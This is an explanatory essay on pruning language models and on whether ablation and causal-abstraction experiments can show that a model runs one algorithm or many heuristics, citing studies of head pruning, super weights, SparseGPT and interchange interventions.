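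On this reading, a computation happens in ordered steps, and several layers share each step. Deleting one layer from a group does little harm if the others compensate well enough, but deleting the whole group should break the computation. This fits both the resilience of the middle layers and the sudden collapse on MMLU after many deletions. It doesn't settle whether the layers in a group apply the same rule or different rules that usually agree, because the loss would fall with depth in much the same way in either case, as long as the layers' errors were independent.

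## Pruning heads and weights: what spare parameters show

Engineers prune trained models to make them cheaper to run, permanently removing weights, attention heads or whole layers while trying to keep the model's performance. Current methods can remove about half of a large model's weights with little change in how well it predicts text. This is not necessarily strong evidence of spare parts, because a model can still perform well after pruning for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves a second part that does the same job.

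### How to choose what to remove

A weight $w_{ij}$ multiplies input $j$ of a layer and adds the result to output $i$. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of the size of their inputs. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input is usually about 1, while another weight is 0.1 and its input is usually about 20. They contribute about 0.5 and 2, but magnitude pruning would remove the second weight first, even though it contributes more.

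A method called Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, also takes the inputs into account. It gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert x_j \rVert_2$ measures the size of input $j$ over a small sample of text. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the others as they were.

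Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjust the surviving weights. Let $H$ be a matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together. If we remove weight $w_m$, the best adjustment to the other weights and the error that remains are

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}.$$

If two inputs each have a typical size of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, removing the second weight causes a squared error of 1. Raising the first weight to 1.9 reduces the error to 0.19, because the first input carries most of the same information. SparseGPT uses a faster approximation of this calculation. This resembles self-repair, but the pruning algorithm makes the repair by changing the weights.

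Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads, neurons or layers. This leaves a smaller ordinary network, which standard hardware can run faster. But it is much harder to remove entire columns of a matrix without damaging the model than to remove the same number of scattered weights, so developers often retrain the model afterwards. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, compresses a Polish language model by combining structured pruning with distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

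### From spare heads to half the weights

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed, one at a time, each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, the half that reads the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those improved it.

Removing heads together did more harm than removing them one at a time. When heads were removed from the entire translation model, starting with those that seemed least important, quality changed little until about 20% were gone and then fell sharply. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. Some heads may therefore have been compensating for each other, but many small, separate contributions would give the same result. If 80 heads each added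 0.05 points to the translation score, the effect of removing any one would be lost in the noise, but removing all of them would lower the score by 4 points.

Some heads became dispensable only as training progressed. When Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model after the first or second pass through the training data, its score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

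In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads by continuing to train the model while they pruned it. They gave each head a gate and added a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its score on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Most of the last heads to be pruned had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

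Some of the remaining heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The result therefore shows how few heads the task needs after training has redistributed functions among the heads, but not that 38 heads were redundant in the original model.

Models that began with so few heads did worse than pruned ones. With 5 encoder heads and a similarly reduced decoder, a pruned model scored 28.90 and one trained from scratch scored 28.41, against 29.6 for the full model. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, also from 2019, could explain why extra parts help during training. They proposed that a large network contains small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone from their original starting weights, and that a larger network is more likely to contain a good one. Voita and colleagues trained their smaller models from new random weights, so those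 models lacked this advantage. If the hypothesis is right, some of the parameters that can be removed from a trained model were useful only because they made it more likely to start with a good subnetwork.

For large language models, retraining after pruning was long too expensive. Frantar and Alistarh showed that it wasn't necessary. They removed half the weights of each model in the OPT family and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between:

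| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 8.21 |

The slight improvement in the largest model seems to be specific to this test text. Magnitude pruning removed just as many weights and destroyed all three models' performance, so half the weights are dispensable only if the method chooses the right half. Adjusting the remaining weights helps but isn't essential, since Wanda doesn't adjust them and performs about as well as SparseGPT, according to *Bielik-Minitron-7B*.

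Larger models were easier to prune, which Frantar and Alistarh tentatively attribute to their having more parameters than they need. In the same OPT family, however, Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair on the name task shrinks as models grow. These results don't contradict each other, because the pruning result concerns text in general and the self-repair result concerns a single task. But if pruning worked mainly because models have backups, we would expect self-repair to increase with model size too.

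### One weight that can ruin a model

Some weights have no substitute. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it could write only gibberish. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy was still 69.2%.

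This "super weight" is in an MLP layer near the start of the network. It amplifies an already large input into an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream. That value stays the same size through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight makes common words and punctuation more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9%.

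Yu and colleagues then removed the weight but restored the enormous value by hand, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The missing value therefore causes part of the damage, and other effects of the same weight cause the rest. Later layers evidently depend on both and can't recreate them.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment with the published locations and saw the same collapse in all five models they tested. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights in the same type of matrix, and nothing happened. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but their evidence for this is weak. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in activity,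 and their results show that most very large weights are harmless to remove, so the five models could have super weights elsewhere.

Importance is uneven beyond these extreme cases too. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, report that in many model families a small subset of parameters has a disproportionate influence, while the vast majority matter very little. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts that are similarly important. A model can therefore tolerate losing half its weights and still have single points of failure, like the toy bottleneck system.

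### Which abilities go first

As with layer removal, multiple-choice tests can hide serious damage. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73% to 61%.

Ordinary pruning has a milder version of this problem. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it in nine languages. Pruning lowered its accuracy when writing out answers by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice, the pruned model could answer 39% only as multiple choice, compared with 12% for English.

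In these cases, the right answer was usually still close to the top, and its first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. On a fixed set of questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's first choice from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at least once in ten random attempts only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

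If many small contributions support each answer, pruning should shrink each answer's lead over the alternatives, and the answers with the smallest leads should change first. The results fit this prediction, but they would also fit a single computation that pruning had made less precise. Some answers counted as wrong were only less specific. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century".

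Reasoning models also lose the ability to finish. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, gave pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model difficult maths problems that the unpruned model could solve. Raising the share of removed weights from 50% to 60% had these effects:

| Outcome | 50% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with the right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
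| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then kept checking and repeating itself until it ran out of space.

The pruned model could still predict where the reasoning should end. When Nguyen and colleagues fed it the unpruned model's solution, it gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of at least 92% at the right place. This fell to about 4% only at 70% pruning. When the model wrote its own solution, it fell into loops more often. Adding one fixed direction to the residual stream made pruned models finish more often and raised their accuracy, so some of the reasoning ability that seemed lost could be recovered without restoring any weights. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning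 Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) notes that pruned models sometimes write so much extra reasoning that they run slower than the originals.

How much an experimenter removes can change which ability suffers most. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reduces the number of experts that mixture-of-experts models use for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight. With six, it kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions and slightly more of its score on tasks with written answers, such as maths and code. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but only 13.5% on maths and code. Errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution. Written reasoning also suffered more than multiple choice when Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers.

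### Three reasons a part can be spare

Some parts may be removable because the model doesn't use them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention model that has to detect a set number of features. If the model has more heads than features, it can lose nearly all the extra heads without doing much worse. Unlike dormant backups, unused parts would still do nothing if the main parts failed, so the two-stage removal that Gong and colleagues use can distinguish the two.

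Another possibility is that two parts do the same job, which is redundancy in the sense that matters for self-repair.

The remaining possibility is that a model computes something only once but uses more numbers than it needs to write the computation down. Take a matrix $W$ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, in which every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column:

$$W = u v^{\top}, \qquad W x = u\,(v \cdot x).$$

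Such a matrix has rank one. Its million entries are all determined by the 1,000 numbers in $u$ and the 1,000 in $v$. For any input $x$, the matrix computes a single number, $v \cdot x$, and multiplies it by the fixed vector $u$. If $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 4)$, the input $(1, 1)$ gives $v \cdot x = 7$, so the output is $(7, 14)$.

We could replace the matrix's million entries with 2,000 numbers, 99.8% fewer, without changing its outputs. But the spare parameters don't provide a second mechanism, because every output depends on $v \cdot x$, and anything that corrupts $v \cdot x$ corrupts them all.

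The large matrix can also tolerate crude pruning. Suppose that on some input, all 1,000 terms of the sum $v \cdot x$ equal 1, and we delete each entry of $W$ with probability one half. Each output is then the sum of about 500 terms, give or take 16. A later normalisation could undo this rough halving, leaving errors of about 3%. If the terms had mixed signs and mostly cancelled out, the same deletion would cause much larger relative errors. So even a single sum can tolerate pruning, because the errors can average out.

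Real weight matrices don't have rank one, but fine-tuning shows that simple changes to large matrices can be useful. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds a low-rank matrix to each original matrix. Subramanian and colleagues used rank 8 on attention matrices with about 4.2 million entries each, so 32,704 numbers were enough to specify each change. They trained only 0.16% as many parameters as there are in the whole model, OLMo-1B, and this raised its accuracy on the science questions from 61% to 67%. The original weights may still be far more complicated than these changes.

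The share of weights that a method can remove counts all three cases together. Removing parts together can reveal duplication. To find a computation that uses more numbers than it needs, researchers can look for a single internal value, such as $v \cdot x$, that controls all the outputs.

### Training a model with almost no spare weights

Researchers can also train a model with few nonzero weights from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

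They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that performed each one well. At the same level of performance on the tasks, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, deleting only a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model contained no adequate backup.

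Simple tasks therefore need very little redundancy. But the training method penalised redundancy, so this result doesn't show how much an ordinary model has. The 16-fold difference doesn't measure it either, because Gao and colleagues designed the constraint to stop a model from spreading one concept over many entries of the residual stream, and ordinary models can spread concepts this way without having a second mechanism. Some duplication also survived, and in one circuit the researchers merged a few seemingly redundant parts by hand.

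A small circuit can also be a heuristic. To decide whether a list is nested, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The circuit has no apparent competing mechanism, yet its rule works only on short enough lists, so removing redundancy from a model doesn't necessarily turn its rules into general algorithms.

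Sparse models are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of their remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match the internal states of ordinary ones. When they changed a sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark changed too. This is preliminary evidence that the two kinds of model represent some of the same things.

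### Relearning after pruning

Unlike self-repair, recovery through further training changes the model's weights, so it can build a mechanism that did not exist before.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked every neuron by how strongly it responded to place names and removed the top half. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, this cut the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure lowered by missed names and false alarms) from 0.937 to 0.034. The remaining network did not compensate immediately, but retraining for two passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915.

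The concept had moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the layer two before it had the largest, at 20%. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something related. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" still responded to "Bronze" after retraining, but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept, but caution that the relationship is not clear.

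The selected neurons weren't always the most important ones. In DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, removing them lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The model recovered in both cases, but after the random removal it needed about six passes through the data instead of two.

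## Whether interventions can tell one algorithm from many heuristics

Researchers have often removed part of a model and found that its answers hardly changed. It is tempting to infer that the model runs no single algorithm. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Removing any one part of the model changes its answers little.
2. If the model ran a unified algorithm, removing a part that carries out one of its steps would break it.
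3. Therefore the model doesn't run a unified algorithm.

The first premise has exceptions, such as the super weights, but it holds for most parts of most models. The second premise is weaker because it assumes each step of an algorithm belongs to exactly one part of the network.

Several parts of a model can carry out the same step, like the modules of a triplicated computer, or supply evidence about the same quantity, like the frequencies in modular addition. When a part is removed, other parts that were counteracting it can also stop doing so, which makes the damage look smaller than the part's contribution. In that case, the model keeps its answer only if something else also supports it.

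The second premise becomes true if we take it to mean that the algorithm would break once we removed every part that carries out a given step. We can't test this by removing one part at a time, and to remove the right parts together, we need some idea of what the steps are. Fragility doesn't show that a model uses an algorithm, either. The sparse model that judges nesting by averaging over brackets depends on one small circuit, but its rule is only a heuristic.

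### An argument that does support heuristics

A much better case for heuristics starts from what the parts do:

1. Several parts each favour the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. They respond to different cues.
3. When the cues disagree, each part still follows its own, so the parts go wrong on different inputs.
4. No shared intermediate result stands between the cues and the answer.

If all four premises hold, no procedure with the same steps throughout accounts for the model's answers. GPT-2 small's position and token signals on the name task satisfy the first three, but both act through the name movers' attention, so the fourth premise fails. The argument applies to how GPT-2 small decides which name to avoid, but not to the task as a whole.

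Ablation alone can't show whether the fourth premise is true. The experimenter has to find out whether the model computes a particular intermediate result and then uses it.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. The highest level covers only the system's inputs and outputs, the lowest covers its physical details, and the algorithmic level between them describes the steps. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, so they already know its lowest level completely. They want to know whether a simpler description of the network is also true.

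One process can have several such descriptions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. If we ignore the individual comparisons, we get a series of passes that each bring the list closer to its final order. If we ignore the passes as well, we get only an unsorted input and a sorted output, which describes every correct sorting method equally well.

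A description that only matches inputs and outputs is therefore too weak. The theory of causal abstraction also requires it to predict what happens when someone interferes with the system. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons, with a rule for reading the variable's value from their activity. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a condition that we can write as

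$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where $N_i$ is the network after a change $i$ to its neurons, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change to its variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

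*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result at a certain location and then adds the third. It answers 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The experimenter also runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activity at that location, and pastes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12.

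An interchange intervention replaces activity the same way resample ablation does, but the experimenter predicts a particular new answer instead of measuring the damage.

A single swap proves little, because the network would also answer 12 if the location held the sum of the first and third numbers (4 + 6 + 2 = 12). Taking the activity from (4, 5, 9) instead separates the two hypotheses, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 15. To prove a hypothesis, its prediction must hold for every pair of inputs, and there are a million pairs if each number is a single digit. Researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, called interchange intervention accuracy.

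An intervention test can provide evidence against a hypothesis. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two models to judge the logical relation between two sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "not every". A BERT model got 88% right, and its internal states partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure. A simpler model got 46% right and showed no such structure.

Redundancy can also make a correct hypothesis fail an intervention test. Suppose the adding network computes the first sum in two places and uses the average. Swapping only one copy gives an average of 6 (from 3 and 9), so the network answers 9 instead of 12. Swapping both copies gives 12. Causal abstraction allows a variable to correspond to any group of neurons, so a network with two copies can still implement a single algorithm, but the experimenter has to find both copies.

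*Position* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind assume the chosen components cover every causal route and the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. It argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a good reason to doubt both assumptions, because they can look irrelevant until other heads are removed.

An average accuracy of 80% might mean that the proposed algorithm describes the network fairly well on all inputs, or that it describes the network perfectly on four fifths of them and fails on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by dividing the inputs into regions according to how pairs of them behave under swaps. If the algorithm were really one heuristic among several, we would expect a clear boundary between the regions where it describes the network well and those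 where it doesn't.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect score may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. On the input (1, 0), both checks succeed in the first method but only one succeeds in the second, so the two methods produce different intermediate results even though they always give the same answer.

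The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, 536 labellings per circuit were consistent with the neurons' activity, or 45,543 in all.
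- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks generally had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

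These numbers are high partly because the task is so simple. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit needs to get just four cases right. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the count fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its parts, which might leave fewer candidate circuits, but it also has far more parts, and nobody could carry out the same count on one.

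Some of the 85 circuits may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count circuits as incompatible if they place the computation in different neurons, but two such circuits could both be parts of one fuller description. Wang and colleagues had the same problem of knowing whether a circuit was complete in their work on GPT-2 small.

That reply doesn't help when two different algorithms both score perfectly. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that also requires a reason for leaving components out of an explanation. They add that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the purpose is to predict or control the network, comparing this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that make the same predictions. But uniqueness matters more when the question is whether a network uses one algorithm or many heuristics, because two explanations that both pass could give opposite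 answers.

There may still be a fact about how the XOR network works, even though the tests that Méloux and colleagues used were too weak to single out one explanation. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts it, identifiability concerns what we can recover from the evidence, not what exists. Stronger tests might narrow down the explanations further.

### When the mapping does the work

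The results also depend on which mappings between network and algorithm a researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens without any restriction. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
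- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer's state still identifies the input. The mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the input, whether or not the network ever computes that value. When a swap should change the answer, the mapping can select a state that produces the new answer, so the mapping in effect runs the algorithm.

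Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the name task had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B, then A" or "A and B, then B". They trained a small neural network to learn the mapping, and it reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

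Two restrictions made the test more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, accuracy roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own skill and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Accuracy was low when they tested a learned mapping on names it had not been trained on. They find the result with linear mappings suggestive but say they can't justify a general preference for such mappings. Some linear mappings scored higher on the task than the model itself, so a linear mapping may learn part of the answer too.

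Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks. In triviality arguments, they reasoned that if any mapping is acceptable, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalisation and prediction offer the most productive approach to the problem. The low accuracy on unseen names shows why this helps. If a researcher has to fit a new mapping for each set of names, the mapping doesn't reveal a procedure that the model applies to names in general.

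### Heads that change roles while the procedure stays

A unified algorithm should also be more stable than the parts that carry it out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for this stability in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved across 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, it searches every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.

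In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads changed function during training while performance on the tasks stayed roughly steady. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it.

To test whether the procedure had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the circuit for the name task into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that information on, and producing the answer. For each step, they disabled the relevant heads and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could have influenced that step. The relevant heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and more than 70% in the last step. In models with at least 160 million parameters, these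 shares stayed fairly stable throughout training and didn't shift suddenly when heads changed roles.

This is some of the best evidence for one procedure carried out by interchangeable parts. A collection of unrelated rules would have no obvious reason to keep the same three steps while its members came and went. But the evidence has several limits:

- Tigges and colleagues chose heads at each checkpoint partly because they behaved like name movers or another known type. This makes it more likely that they would find the same types every time, though not that these heads would keep accounting for most of the effect.
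- A share of 50% leaves room for a good deal of other computation.
- The test covered ordinary prompts, on which a different rule could give the same answers.
- It followed the procedure on only one task and in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may well show different trends.

The models also differed in some details. The smallest one that learned the task did without duplicate-token heads, for example.

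*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation between separately trained networks. The study looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, copied from another prompt, make the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads on the name task. Five models with the same design, trained from different random starting points, needed two each, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. With a 95% threshold, one model went from needing two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training.

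Two models that use different numbers of heads may still run the same algorithm, because two heads in one might perform the same function as three in the other. The results of He and colleagues and of Tigges and colleagues both suggest that a list of heads is the wrong level for comparing algorithms.

### Facts and levels of description

Those who see an algorithm in these models can reply that a large enough set of heuristics with a shared output is an algorithm, one that applies every rule, adds up the scores and picks the highest. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose links carry operations on data, and this procedure would qualify. A pocket calculator has a method for adding long numbers even though none of its logic gates can add them alone. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate routes for a sum's size and last digit together give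 the right answer on every simple addition prompt tested.

This reply defines "algorithm" too broadly, since a program that looks up each answer in a finite table would also qualify. Calling a model's rules an algorithm in this sense barely helps us predict how the model will handle a new case.

The other side can reply that unusual inputs reveal the difference, because a heuristic works only where its cue is reliable, while a general step works for any value of its variables. For instance, GPT-2 small made far more mistakes on the name task when prompts repeated both names.

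Algorithms also have limits, as the Ariane 5 failure showed, so the pattern of a system's failures is more informative than the fact that it fails. A single procedure should fail at a point predictable from its steps, while separate rules should fail on largely unrelated inputs.

He and colleagues offer a precise way to tell whether such a disagreement is about facts. They define $D^*$ as the information that each trial of the best available experiment provides against the nearest mechanism for which a claim is false. To establish a claim with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the experimenter needs on average at least

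$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the numerator is about 3, so a $D^*$ of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials and a $D^*$ of 0.01 requires 300. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. This is the situation of someone who removes parts of the toy vote systems and tests them only on "The keys". Adding "The keys to the cabinet" makes $D^*$ positive, and the question becomes answerable.

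The two sides also need different numbers of interventions to support their claims. Showing that some small set of heads is sufficient takes one example. In seven instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 such claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no single head or pair of heads is sufficient took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, because they had to rule out every pair. A claim that a model has one procedure and no other route also requires ruling out alternatives, so it takes more interventions to establish.

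People can accept all the same experimental results and still disagree about whether a model uses one algorithm or many heuristics. Seiller compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly takes a remainder, and the other finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that follows the second version also follows the first, but a program that finds remainders by long division follows only the first. Whether the two versions are the same algorithm depends on whether we care how the program gets the remainder.

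Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case where even the effect of an intervention depends on how the system is described. The task is to decide, for two pairs of binary inputs, whether both pairs match or both differ. One description has the system check each pair and compare the results. Another has it check the first pair but compute the answer directly from all four inputs, without using that check. A reversible change of variables turns one description into the other. Changing only the result of the first pair's check reverses the answer under the first description and leaves it unchanged under the second, because the intervention is a different physical change in each. To choose between the descriptions, we need an independent reason to prefer one set of variables, such as evidence that they correspond to separate parts of the system.

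The dispute over language models therefore becomes mostly factual only once both sides specify the intermediate variables, the mappings they allow and the range of inputs. For example, Llama 3 8B's arithmetic neurons might follow separate rules or sample a common set of waves. This is a factual question because the two accounts predict different damage when an experimenter removes a whole frequency. If the neurons did sample common waves, people could still disagree about whether thousands of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of sums should be called "heuristics", and no intervention would settle that disagreement.
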